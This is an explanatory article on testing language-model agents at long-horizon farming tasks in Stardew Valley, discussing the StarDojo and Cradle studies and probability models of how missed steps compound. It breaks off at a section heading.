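# Long-horizon planning in sandbox games: testing language-model agents on multi-day production chains

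## Growing a crop from seed to harvest as a task for an agent

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now to reach a goal many dependent steps away. Researchers often study it in language models using sandbox games, which are open-world video games with no compulsory storyline, where players farm, build, mine and trade under fixed rules. Some tests require a routine that lasts many simulated days, in which the player plants a crop, waters it each day and harvests it before the season ends. Researchers reason that because each action is simple and the rules fit on a page, any difficulty should come from keeping the routine going.

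A language model by itself only takes in text (and images, if it is multimodal) and produces text. It becomes a language-model agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program sends the model a description of the game's current state, the model outputs an action, and the program carries out the action and sends the new state. One round of this loop is a step. A game day is one simulated day, which usually takes several steps. When it ends, crops grow and the player's energy returns.

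The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the observations, the prompt that explains the controls, the list of permitted commands and any memory the agent has. Scaffolds differ widely in how much one command does. A high-level action, such as watering every plant on the farm, combines many small movements, while low-level control requires the agent to walk, turn and use each tool tile by tile or key by key. Scaffolds also differ in memory. Some keep an episodic summary, a running written record of past events that the agent rereads before acting. Others keep almost nothing, so for information about earlier steps the agent can use only what the game still shows.

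*StarDojo* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse scaffold and 1,000 test tasks built on the farming game Stardew Valley. At each step the agent receives a screenshot, a text listing of the 7×7 square of tiles around its character, and general facts such as the time, the date and how much money it has. It also receives a record of the previous step, but no older ones. It can reply with at most two commands, such as "move to this tile" and "use the tool in hand, facing down". The game pauses while the model works out its answer.

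### The rules of the farm

Stardew Valley is a two-dimensional, top-down game in which the player manages a run-down farm. According to the Stardew Valley Wiki's *Day Cycle* page, a game day runs from 6 AM to 2 AM and takes 14 minutes of real time if nothing pauses the clock. Going to bed at any hour ends the day and starts the next one at 6 AM, so an agent can waste a day by going to bed before it has watered anything. A character still awake at 2 AM passes out. If this happens away from home, the player loses a tenth of their money, up to 1,000g ("g" is gold, the game's currency).

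Most tools also use energy, which starts at 270 points and is restored by a night's sleep. According to the Stardew Valley Wiki's *Energy* page, going to bed at 12:10 AM reduces this recovery by 2.5%, going at 1 AM by 25%, and staying up until 2 AM by half. A character who reaches zero energy becomes exhausted, moves slowly and also loses half of that night's recovery, which leaves less energy for the next day. At −15, the character passes out and the day ends.

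The calendar has four seasons of 28 days each, and most crops grow in only one of them. To plant, the player tills the soil with a hoe, puts a seed in the tilled tile and wets the tile with a watering can. The hoe and the can both use energy, but sowing does not. Crops grow overnight. According to the Stardew Valley Wiki's *Crops* page, a crop that gets no water during the day survives but does not grow that night. This also applies on the day a seed is sown, so the player gains nothing by sowing early if the soil stays dry. Rain waters outdoor crops, according to the wiki's *Sulama Kapları* page (Turkish for "watering cans"), and a ripe crop that yields only one harvest can stay in the field without further water.

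According to the Stardew Valley Wiki, every crop that is out of season withers on the 1st of the new season, even if it is ripe. A few crops, such as corn, grow in two seasons and survive the change between them. The agent must harvest the rest by the 28th.

The player can sell the harvest to a merchant, who pays on the spot, or put it in the farm's shipping bin at any time. According to the Stardew Valley Wiki's *Shipping* page, the player receives the same amount for goods left in the bin, but only after sleeping that night.

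### One parsnip, day by day

The parsnip is the natural first crop. It grows only in spring, and the Stardew Valley Wiki's *Parsnip Seeds* page notes that every new player receives fifteen seeds from the town's mayor and an early quest to plant and harvest at least one. Further seeds cost 20g each at the general store, and an ordinary parsnip sells for 35g. The crop has four growth stages of one day each. The game does not count the day of planting, so a parsnip planted on the 1st of spring and watered every day is ripe on the morning of the 5th.

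| Day | See | Do | Remember | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear tile of soil within reach | Till, sow, water, go to bed | Where the seed is | Where to plant, how many seeds to use, when to sleep |
| 2 | Whether the tile is wet or dry, and whether it is raining | Walk back to the tile and water it if dry | That a crop is growing and needs water today | Whether to water before or after other work |
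| 3 | The same, plus whether the can still holds water | Water; refill the can if empty | How far along the crop is | How much energy to spend elsewhere |
| 4 | The same | Water for the last time | That tomorrow's job is a different one | Whether to stay near the farm |
| 5 | That the plant is ripe | Harvest, then sell | That the goal was a harvested parsnip | Bin now, or a merchant once the shop opens |
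| 6 | The money, if the parsnip went into the bin | Buy more seed, if the aim is income | What the last round earned | Whether enough of the season is left for another round |

Growing one crop takes few commands. On day 1 the agent selects the hoe and swings it, selects the seed and places it, and selects the watering can and pours. That is six commands, or three steps at StarDojo's rate of two commands per step, plus walking and going to bed. Days 2 to 4 need fewer. Tan and colleagues allow 150 steps for their hardest class of task, which looks ample for one plant if the agent wastes few steps. Their smaller set of 100 tasks includes almost the same exercise with garlic, which also takes four nights.

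The "remember" column is harder than it looks under a sparse scaffold. On the morning of day 2, the character wakes in bed. The text listing reaches three tiles in each direction, so it covers some of the bedroom floor but not the field outside. The agent remembers only the previous step, in which it went to sleep. The prompt still states the task, so the agent knows it must produce a crop, but it has to go outside and look to find out whether it has already sown one, and where. A human player remembers this overnight, but the agent must work it out again every morning. If it wrongly concludes, say, that the seed is still in the bag, it spends the whole day on the wrong work.

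With more plants, the agent has more to keep track of. Suppose it sows all fifteen of the mayor's seeds and no rain falls. The first watering can holds 40 charges and wets one tile per charge. The agent uses 15 charges on each of the first two days, so on day 3 the can runs dry after the tenth plant. An agent that refills it at the nearest pond loses a few steps. If the agent instead keeps making the watering motion with an empty can and assumes the job is done, the last five plants stay dry and ripen on day 6, a day after the others. The field then needs two harvests and two sets of decisions. Crows may also start eating the crops if a player grows more than fifteen without a scarecrow, so a sixteenth plant adds the task of setting one up.

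### Why researchers treat it as a test of planning

In an appendix describing the farming tasks, Tan and colleagues argue that these tasks seriously test multi-step reasoning and long-term planning. The hard ones span several days, and the daily chores form what they call a production chain, in which each stage needs the product of the one before. The agent has to plant the seed in tilled soil and water the plant day after day before it can harvest anything. A missed step, they write, "could delay or even prevent maturation", and they conclude that the agent has to divide up its time and resources by itself.

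The wording about a missed step is accurate, but delay and failure come about differently. Under the game's rules, a day without water only delays the crop. The delay becomes a failure if it pushes the harvest past a deadline, either the end of the season or, in the benchmark, the step limit. The rest of the argument combines several demands that are better treated separately, because growing a single parsnip tests some of them heavily and others hardly at all.

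One difficulty is delayed reward. The player buys seed and spends energy on day 1 but earns no money from the crop until day 5 or 6, whereas chopping wood yields wood at once. An agent that values each action only by what it brings in that day would never water a plant on day 2. To do so, it has to connect the watering with a harvest several days off. The instruction "grow and harvest one parsnip" already supplies most of that connection. The task is harder when the goal is simply to earn money and the agent has to work out for itself that farming is profitable.

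Watering is also repetitive and gives little feedback. The soil shows whether it has been watered today, but the game doesn't indicate whether the schedule as a whole is on track or warn the player when a day goes by without water. Whether a missed day is visible depends on the crop. A parsnip enters a new stage every night, so a careful player can notice the morning after a dry day that the plant has not changed. Cauliflower takes twelve nights and spends four of them in each of two stages, so a plant in the middle of one of those stages looks the same the next morning whether or not it was watered. The agent has to keep watering because it knows the rule, without the game rewarding or correcting it along the way.

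The order of the work is mostly fixed. Tilling must come first and harvesting last, but on the first day the player can water either before or after sowing, with no difference in the result, according to the Stardew Valley Wiki. A model that has read gardening advice or the wiki can probably recite the correct order. The fixed order tests whether the agent acts on the sequence it knows and notices when an early step has failed. If it hoes the wrong tile, the steps that follow are wasted until it goes back.

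Growing a crop also competes with other activities for time and energy. Watering draws on the same 270 energy points as mining and woodcutting, and the agent can't buy more seed in town until the shops open, which for most is 9 AM. This part of the task comes closest to planning in the ordinary sense of weighing one use of the day against another. A single parsnip barely requires this, since three or four tool uses leave nearly the whole day free. The competition starts to matter when the field is large, or when a second goal takes the agent away from the farm when it should be watering.

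None of the seven models that Tan and colleagues tested, all released by April 2025, completed a hard farming task. That result alone does not show that their planning failed. The researchers reviewed the errors of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found that it misjudged whether a tile next to it was watered, and sometimes assumed that an earlier action had worked when it had not. Either mistake can delay the crop by a day even if the agent's plan is perfect.

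### How it differs from a long sitting and from a puzzle

Growing a crop takes little work, but the agent has to do it at particular times and cannot make up for a missed watering later. The plant advances by at most one day each night, so watering twice on day 4 does not replace the water missing on day 3. Between waterings, the agent has to do something else or sleep, then return to the crop without being prompted. Chopping twenty pieces of wood, another of StarDojo's tasks, also takes many steps, but the agent can do it in one go and make up for ten wasted steps with ten more.

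Growing a parsnip is partly like solving a puzzle, because much of the work can be planned in advance. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another under fixed rules, everything relevant is visible at the start and every move works as intended, so the solver can write down all the moves and then carry them out without looking. Much of the parsnip's schedule can also be listed: till, sow, water on four days, harvest on the fifth. Even the weather does little damage to this list, since watering on a rainy day only wastes some energy. The list fails when something happens that its writer could not have known in advance, such as a swing that hits the neighbouring tile, a can that runs dry or a character who wakes up short of energy after a late night. The agent needs something closer to a standing rule (go out each morning, look at the soil, water whatever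 is dry, pick whatever is ripe), and it needs to check that each action worked. For a single parsnip, the rule is short and never changes. With a mixed field, limited energy and a season running out, a list written on day 1 will not work, because the agent has to keep revising what it does based on what it finds each morning.

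## What one missed day costs

In Stardew Valley, what a day without water costs the player depends on the date and on what the crop is for.

A missed day often causes only a delay. If an agent forgets to water its parsnip on day 3, it harvests a day late and still gets the full price. The Stardew Valley Wiki compares crops by profit per growing day, and on that measure the delay lowers the parsnip's profit from 3.75g to 3g a day. A cauliflower seed costs 80g, and the crop sells for 175g after twelve nights, so a one-day delay lowers its profit only from about 7.9g to 7.3g a day.

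Near the end of the season, the same lapse can destroy the crop. If the agent sows a cauliflower on the 16th of spring and waters it every day, it ripens on the 28th, the last day of the season. One missed day pushes the harvest to the 1st of summer, when the plant withers, wasting the 80g seed and eleven days of watering.

A missed step can also leave the next stage without an input. For example, an agent with no money has to sell three parsnips to buy a cauliflower seed. If it leaves them in its bag overnight instead of putting them in the shipping bin, it can't buy the seed the next morning. Some goals need several crops. The Spring Crops Bundle, a set of items that the player collects and hands in, is complete only when it has a parsnip, a green bean, a potato and a cauliflower.

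Finally, exhaustion or a late night can reduce what the agent can do the next day. According to the Stardew Valley Wiki, the two penalties add up, so an agent that runs out of energy and goes to bed at 1 AM wakes with roughly a quarter of its usual energy and may not be able to water a large field. (Energy also limits how much an agent can plant, which is why the Orak benchmark, covered below, has a 24-seed limit.) Exhaustion can be hard to notice because eating brings the energy bar back above zero, but the character stays exhausted for the rest of the day, and the game doesn't show this until the next morning.

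### If every day has to go right

The simplest model leaves out these differences and counts any missed day as a failure. Suppose an agent does each day's work correctly with probability p, independently of the other days. It then gets n days right in a row with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.95, an illustrative value not taken from any test, the agent waters a parsnip on all four days with probability 0.81 and a cauliflower on all twelve with probability 0.54.

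The value of p depends on how much the agent has to do in a day. If a day's work takes m actions and each one succeeds with probability a, then p = aᵐ. Five actions at 99% each give a p of 0.95. Twenty give 0.82, and the chance of twelve perfect days falls to 9%. An agent with a command that waters the whole field performs one action instead of twenty. If that command also works 99% of the time, the agent has an 89% chance of completing the twelve days. Two agents that are equally reliable per action can therefore get very different scores if their scaffolds differ.

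An agent's score also depends on how the benchmark defines success. Suppose an agent growing the fifteen parsnips from the mayor's seeds waters each plant correctly 99% of the time. The chance that all fifteen are ripe on day 5 is the chance that all 60 waterings are correct, which is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. Each parsnip has a 96% chance of being ripe on time, so the agent would pick more than fourteen on average. It would therefore fail nearly half the time if the benchmark required all fifteen, but would get almost full marks if the score were the number of ripe parsnips.

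The formula can also be turned around to find the longest chain that an agent completes with a given probability s. The condition is that pⁿ is at least s. Taking logarithms gives n ln(p) ≥ ln(s), and because ln(p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≤ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with a p = 0.95 chance of completing each day has about a 50% chance of completing 13 days in a row and about a 90% chance of completing 2. At p = 0.99, it has about the same chances of completing 68 days and 10 days.

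*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to on single-step tests. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the length of the chain that an agent completes half the time, from 34 steps to 68. The formula, which the paper credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never corrects an error. The paper states both assumptions but uses them only for the derivation, and its own experiments show accuracy falling as the task goes on.

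### Spare days

Few farming tasks are as strict as pⁿ. If an agent needs n good days and has k days to spare, it succeeds as long as it misses at most k of the n + k days available. For independent misses, the probability is

Σ C(n + k, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k

where C(n + k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i days the agent misses. With k = 0, the sum reduces to pⁿ.

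The last watering that can help a spring crop is on the 27th, because a plant that ripens on the night of the 28th withers at once. An agent that sows a cauliflower on the 16th has twelve days to water it, and one that sows on the 14th has fourteen. The table gives the chance that the plant ripens in time, again using made-up miss rates.

| Day sown | Spare days | Ripe in time, 5% daily miss rate | Ripe in time, 10% daily miss rate |
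|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Sowing two days earlier cuts the chance of failure from 46% to 3%, even if the agent waters no more reliably. To get the same result with no spare days, the agent would have to cut its miss rate from 5% to about 0.25%. A test with a generous deadline is therefore a poor measure of daily reliability. An agent that forgets one watering in ten would still pass 94% of the time if it sowed on the 13th.

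The agent often chooses how much slack to leave. For example, it could sow a cauliflower on the 1st, harvest it on the 13th and sow another the same day. The two crops need 24 of the 27 watering days, which leaves three to spare. At a 5% miss rate, the second crop ripens in time with probability 0.96. But each day lost on the first crop leaves one fewer spare day for the second, so the agent has to count its misses or at least check the date before spending another 80g.

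### Mistakes that cluster, go unnoticed or get repaired

In practice, agents' mistakes are not independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, using models from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Every step in the first two fields was labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the increase may come from pooling easy and hard tasks, since runs on hard tasks have more errors of every kind. But the increase is much too large to ignore, and the same pattern could easily arise in farming. An agent that wakes up short of energy after a late night may miss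 a second day because of the first, and one that mistakes a dry tile for a wet one may do so again the next day.

Slack can help less when missed days cluster. Suppose an agent still misses 5% of days overall, but has a 50% chance of missing the day after a miss. The misses now come in runs, with longer clean stretches between them. A cauliflower sown on the 16th, with no slack, has a 0.71 chance of ripening rather than the 0.54 given by the pⁿ model, because a clean stretch of twelve days is more likely. One sown on the 14th has two spare days, but a single run of misses can exceed them, so its chance is 0.90 rather than the 0.97 given by the slack formula.

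How many days a mistake loses also depends on when the agent notices it. If it sees the dry tile the same afternoon, it can water the plant and lose nothing. If it notices the next morning, it has lost one day, and if it never notices, it may lose every remaining day. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and never noticed the first mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it on their own in about one run in seven. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of six agents working across several computer applications, reports that when agents noticed a bad decision without a hint, they took between 9.3 and 42.1 steps on average to do so. At three steps per game day, the plant would lose three nights' growth even with the shorter delay.

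Whether agents recover from mistakes seems to depend heavily on feedback from the environment. In Rahman and colleagues' software tasks, agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages revealed what they had missed. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, since little in their environment confirmed whether a fix had worked. A farming game also shows no error message when a tile is dry.

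In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar contrast in a survival game with 14 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model played for seven hours. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site, although one had 468 attempts rejected first. Agents were less dependable when the game did not prompt them. Five built all 37 pieces of a house, but only three of them then fitted a lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone and appears on the same page of the instructions. The other two, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on once the counter reached 37 out of 37. One run per model can't show how often each model forgets the lock, but it does show that current models can still skip a small, documented step that no error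 or counter points to, and watering is such a step.

An agent can repair some mistakes by checking the field before going to bed. If it catches four out of five missed waterings in time to fix them, its effective miss rate falls from 5% to 1%, and a cauliflower with no spare days ripens with probability 0.89 instead of 0.54. The agent has to look at the soil, because rereading its own record won't reveal a watering it recorded by mistake.

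The value of p also changes during a task. Some models make more errors once their own earlier errors are in the text they are reading. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 agent runs, reports that the mix of failures shifted as tasks got longer, and that the main bottlenecks were forgetting and faulty planning of subtasks.

### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

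Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tested the idea behind pⁿ against data from real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measures a task's length by how long a human would need to complete it, and proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, however far it has got. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, which is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

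Under this model, the task length that an agent can handle with success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the length it can handle with success rate q. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of days. The lengths for 80% and 99% success should be about a third and a seventieth of the length for 50%.

The data came from Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They ran agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best model then available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, while Ord's rule predicts 19. Ord drew his curves over METR's and judged that both fit the data about equally well,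 although his have one adjustable parameter and METR's have two. He called the evidence "merely suggestive" and asked for a proper statistical comparison.

He also pointed out two problems. The first is that humans did better on long tasks than they would with a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. The second is that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the agents' average failure rate over all tasks will appear to fall with time, even when it is constant within every task.

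In January 2026, Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard way to model time until failure. The curve's shape parameter equals 1 if the failure rate is constant, is below 1 if the rate falls over time and is above 1 if it rises. It was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, and the effect is stronger in people. Hamilton added that the Weibull curve fits no better overall than METR's own, and that longer tasks in the data also tend to be more difficult, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate.

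This persuaded Ord to drop the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, he accepts that the rate probably falls within a task. Agents should then do better than his earlier model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons also suggests a falling rate. Kwa and colleagues found the 80% horizon to be four to six times shorter, whereas a constant rate would make it about three times shorter. It remains unclear how long a task an agent can do almost without fail. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and the data are not enough to show which is right.

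Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that Ord and Hamilton drew a conclusion that this kind of data cannot support. Zhao proves and extends a point about easy and hard tasks that Ord had made in a footnote. Suppose half of all crops are easy to look after, with a 1% chance of a miss each day, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. On day 1, the average miss rate is 10.5%. By day 11, most of the hard crops have already had a miss, so the crops with a perfect record are mainly easy ones, and their average miss rate is 3%. The average falls because hard crops drop out of the group, while the rate for each crop stays the same. Zhao proves that a success curve of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

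Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs of the same task had the same outcome every time, whereas about 60% would have if runs failed independently. We would expect this if some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length. When Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, no version of the main analysis showed it falling, and for five of the strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases it seemed to rise. But that interpretation assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task.

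Zhao's experiments suggest that a model's reliability on the same steps can depend on how long the whole task is. Qwen3-8B was given chains of simple arithmetic, with each 24-step problem identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for the first model and about half for the second. Both are fairly small open models, and neither had to act in an environment, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the results do undermine using a single p for tasks of different lengths. The equivalent test on a farm would compare how reliably an agent waters a cauliflower and a parsnip over the first four days of each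 crop.

Human minutes may also not be a sensible unit for these games. Ord left open whether the half-life holds outside METR's tasks, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis any benchmark where human time predicts success less strongly than a set minimum. Farming looks like a poor fit. Someone who waters one parsnip each morning and goes straight back to bed might spend five minutes on the whole crop. An agent with a half-life of 59 minutes should manage a five-minute task 94% of the time, yet models from the same period completed none of StarDojo's hard farming tasks. This is probably partly because a person can check a tile at a glance, so this step adds almost nothing to the human time, however hard it is for an agent.

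## Cradle, 2024: one parsnip grown from screenshots and key presses

By July 2024, a language-model agent had grown and harvested a parsnip in four out of five attempts. *CRADLE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scaffold behind it, Cradle, which is designed to operate any computer program the way a person does, by looking at the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. The team tried it on four commercial games and five everyday applications. Cradle gets no data from inside the game, unlike the agents in StarDojo, a later benchmark by Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025).

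Most of these results come from the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a few come from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the parsnip task with a newer model, although Tan, in slides on *CRADLE* for a 2025 conference, expects the agent to improve as the underlying models do. The case is still useful because Tan and colleagues published their prompts, so readers can check how much of the plan came from the model.

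### Seeing the farm and acting on it

GPT-4o had trouble with the game's pixel art, and much of the scaffold works around this. The scaffold divides each screenshot into a grid of three rows and five columns and has the model describe each cell. It also adds a blue band on the left edge and a yellow band on the right, which made the model much better at telling left from right. The model always skipped a few items when it listed the contents of the toolbar, so the scaffold cuts out each item and has the model identify it separately, with help from image matching.

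To act, the model chooses up to two skills per step. A skill is a short stored piece of code that presses the right keys. The basic skills move the character in one of four directions for a chosen time, select a toolbar slot, use the selected tool, or interact with whatever is in front of the character, which is how it sows and harvests. Tan and colleagues also supplied four composite skills, which chain many small movements together:

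- getting from the bed to the outside of the house
- entering the house and walking to the bed
- reaching and going through a door
- buying an item from a shopkeeper

Cradle's developers wrote composite skills for the start and end of each day because GPT-4o could not position the character precisely enough by itself. There is no composite skill for watering, so in the field the model has to use low-level actions to walk to the plant, select the watering can and use it.

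### Keeping count over four nights

At each step, the scaffold prompts the model first to describe the screen and last to choose an action. The two prompts in between matter more here.

In the self-reflection prompt, the model compares the screen before and after its last action to judge whether the action worked. This helped in a shopping task when the character got stuck against an obstacle while walking left towards home. The model detected that the character had not moved and sent it upwards around the obstacle. But the prompt also instructs the model to count an action as successful unless it is completely sure that it failed, so a watering that missed the plant could easily pass as done.

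In its reply to the task inference prompt, the model picks the next small job, such as watering the seed, and updates the episodic summary. Cradle keeps detailed records of only the last five steps, because Tan and colleagues found that a longer history made the model hallucinate. A successful parsnip run took about 24 steps spread over five game days, so five steps cover roughly one day. Cradle keeps older information only if the model has written it into the summary.

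The summary is organised by day and includes a count. On the third morning, it might include that the agent sowed and watered on Thursday, watered again on Friday, and has two waterings left. The agent can then read what it did the day before instead of going to look.

The model rewrites the summary at every step, so it has to keep the count correct through about 24 rewrites. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of corrupting the count (an illustrative figure), it would stay correct to the end in only 79% of runs. A cauliflower takes twelve nights to grow and would need more than twice as many rewrites.

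### Four harvests in five runs

The Cultivation task is to till the soil, sow a parsnip, water it every day and harvest at least one, within 100 steps. Tan and colleagues gave each agent five runs and counted a run as successful only if the agent obtained the parsnip. For comparison, they adapted three earlier agent designs, ReAct, Reflexion and Voyager, and also ran Cradle with Claude 3 Opus.

| Agent | Parts | Successful runs | Difficulty reported |
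|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle with GPT-4o | All | 4 of 5, averaging 24 steps | |
| ReAct-like, GPT-4o | Screen description, skills and action choice | 0 of 5 | Did not recognise a ripe parsnip |
| Reflexion-like, GPT-4o | The same, plus self-reflection and episodic memory | 0 of 5 | Did not recognise a ripe parsnip |
| Voyager-like, GPT-4o | Cradle with text descriptions instead of images | 0 of 5 | Leaving the house and returning to it |
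| Cradle with Claude 3 Opus | All | 0 of 5 | Locating the character and the crop |

Cradle's successful runs took an average of 24 steps, which is close to the minimum. By a rough count, the minimum is 17 to 21 steps: six on the planting day, three or four on each of the other three watering days, and two or three for the harvest.

Five runs per agent is a small sample. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. The gap between Cradle and the other agents is harder to put down to luck. If all five agents had been equally good, the chance that all four harvests would fall to this one version of Cradle is about 1 in 2,500. (This treats the runs as independent, which they may not quite be, since Tan and colleagues used the setting that makes the model's output vary least.)

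Tan and colleagues attribute the gap to the episodic summary. The ReAct-like and Reflexion-like agents sometimes got the plant to sprout but never harvested it, because GPT-4o could not tell by looking when it was ripe. Cradle used the same model and presumably had the same trouble, but it got around this by counting how many times it had watered the plant.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. Tan and colleagues describe the Reflexion-like agent as having episodic memory, yet they also write that it lacked the memory needed for summaries. This is probably because Cradle writes its summary inside the task inference prompt, and this agent had no task inference. Removing task inference would also have removed the choice of the next job, the running count, and the prompt's statement that a seed needs four days of watering. The agent may have failed because it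 couldn't keep count, or because it hadn't been told how many days to count. The comparison can't separate these causes because none of the five agents had the summary without the four-day figure, or the figure without the summary.

The failures with Claude 3 Opus are easier to interpret. That agent had the summary and the four-day rule, but it still harvested nothing because it failed to get the character in front of the plant. It had difficulty locating the character and the crop, and it moved the character too often.

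### A shorter errand with a worse result

Cradle did worse at Shopping, a task that doesn't require growing a crop. The agent has to walk to the general store in town, buy seeds and return home, also within 100 steps. It succeeded in one of five runs.

Shopping takes fewer days than Cultivation but demands much more walking, which may explain why the agent succeeded at it less often. In Cultivation, composite skills take the character out of the house each morning and back to bed each night, so the model only has to navigate the area around the plant. In Shopping, it has to find its way across maps, and GPT-4o could not reliably tell from a single picture whether a rock or tree was in the way. With five runs per task, the gap of four successes to one could still be chance, since two equally difficult tasks would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten.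 But the gap is consistent with what Tan and colleagues report about the model's vision, and the *Cradle* project page also attributes the agent's remaining deficit against human players in Stardew Valley to GPT-4o's limited vision.

Results from another game, Dealer's Life 2, support the same conclusion. The agent runs a pawn shop for seven game days, buying items from customers and reselling them. Cradle made a profit in all five runs, averaging 39.6%. The buttons are always in the same place, and Tan and colleagues supplied a skill for each one, so the model mostly had to read text and name prices. The agent could manage a week of work when the game required little visual interpretation or movement. The comparison with farming is loose, because a missed watering delays the harvest, while a bad deal does not undo earlier work.

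### What the prompt had already settled

Tan and colleagues describe Cultivation as requiring long-term memory and reasoning. As an example of task inference, they report that Cradle broke the "vague" task of cultivating and harvesting a parsnip into four parts: till the soil, plant the seeds, water them once a day for four days, and harvest.

Most of that breakdown was already in the prompt. In the instructions for writing the summary, Tan and colleagues tell the model that it needs to water a seed for four days. They also give an example in which the agent digs, plants and waters on Thursday the 4th, waters again on Friday, and works out each time how many waterings remain. The example shows the order of the steps, how long the job takes and how to count the waterings, and the model had to apply this to its own dates.

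The paper's longer wording of the task lists the same steps and closely follows the text of the game's early parsnip quest, which the Stardew Valley Wiki reproduces. The published prompt has only a placeholder for the task description, so it isn't clear whether the model received the longer or the shorter version, but this hardly matters given the worked example.

Other instructions removed decisions that a player would normally make. One was to go home and sleep until the next day after watering the seed, which settled how to spend the rest of the day and kept the agent from running out of energy or staying up late. Another was "Do not check the growth status of the crop." Tan and colleagues give no reason next to this instruction, but since GPT-4o could not recognise a ripe parsnip, looking at the plant might have led it to disregard a correct count.

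In defence of the prompt, a human beginner gets much of the same help. The quest explains the order of work, and the seed's in-game description gives its growing time as four days, according to the Stardew Valley Wiki. A beginner, however, would also look at the plant to see whether it was ready. Tan and colleagues were not aiming to test planning. They wanted to show that one scaffold could operate many programs without special access, and giving it some knowledge of each game was a reasonable way to do that.

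Without checking the plant, the agent has to rely on its count of waterings. If the water misses the plant on day 2 but the model records the watering as a success, the summary on day 5 will show four waterings when the plant has grown for only three nights. The agent will try to harvest and get nothing. It could notice that no parsnip has appeared in the toolbar and water again, but it would have to guess how many more days the plant needed.

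The agent had plenty of time for such guesses. Each lost day uses about four steps, so an agent that normally needs 24 steps could lose nearly twenty days before reaching the limit of 100. The weather may have helped too. The saved game for this task starts on day 2, and an older revision of the Stardew Valley Wiki lists guaranteed rain on the 3rd of spring in the first year. If that still held in the version Tan and colleagues used, the rain replaced one of the four waterings. Because the agent could lose so many days and still succeed, the result is weak evidence of how reliably Cradle waters crops.

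### The planning that remained

Under these instructions, the agent should leave the house each morning and read the count. If the count is below four, it should water the plant, add one to the count and go to bed. If the count is four, it should harvest the plant. A programmer could write this routine in a few lines, and the program would always keep the count correctly. The difficult part would be getting the program to find the plant on the screen and move the character in front of it.

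The model still had to pick a place to dig, choose the right tool, decide whether each small job was finished, and switch from watering to harvesting based on the count. It also had to stay on the task over several nights using only its own notes, which the Reflexion-like agent apparently could not do. This took memory and control, and succeeding in four runs out of five was an achievement for a model that often misread the screen. But it never had to work out a schedule, weigh the crop against another use of the day, or change its plan because of something it found in the field.

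The same prompt would not work for other crops. An agent that planted cauliflower and followed the prompt literally would water it for four days and try to harvest on the fifth, eight days too early.

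## The StarDojo benchmark: no multi-day farming task completed

Cradle's prompt included the watering schedule. The prompt in StarDojo, which Tan and colleagues released a year later, describes what a hoe and a watering can are for, but not how long a crop takes to grow or how often it needs water. Seven models each tried three times to grow a single garlic with this prompt, and all 21 attempts failed. The same models also failed most of the tasks that take only one game day, so it's unclear whether they failed to grow garlic because it requires planning over several days.

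### Four hard farming tasks

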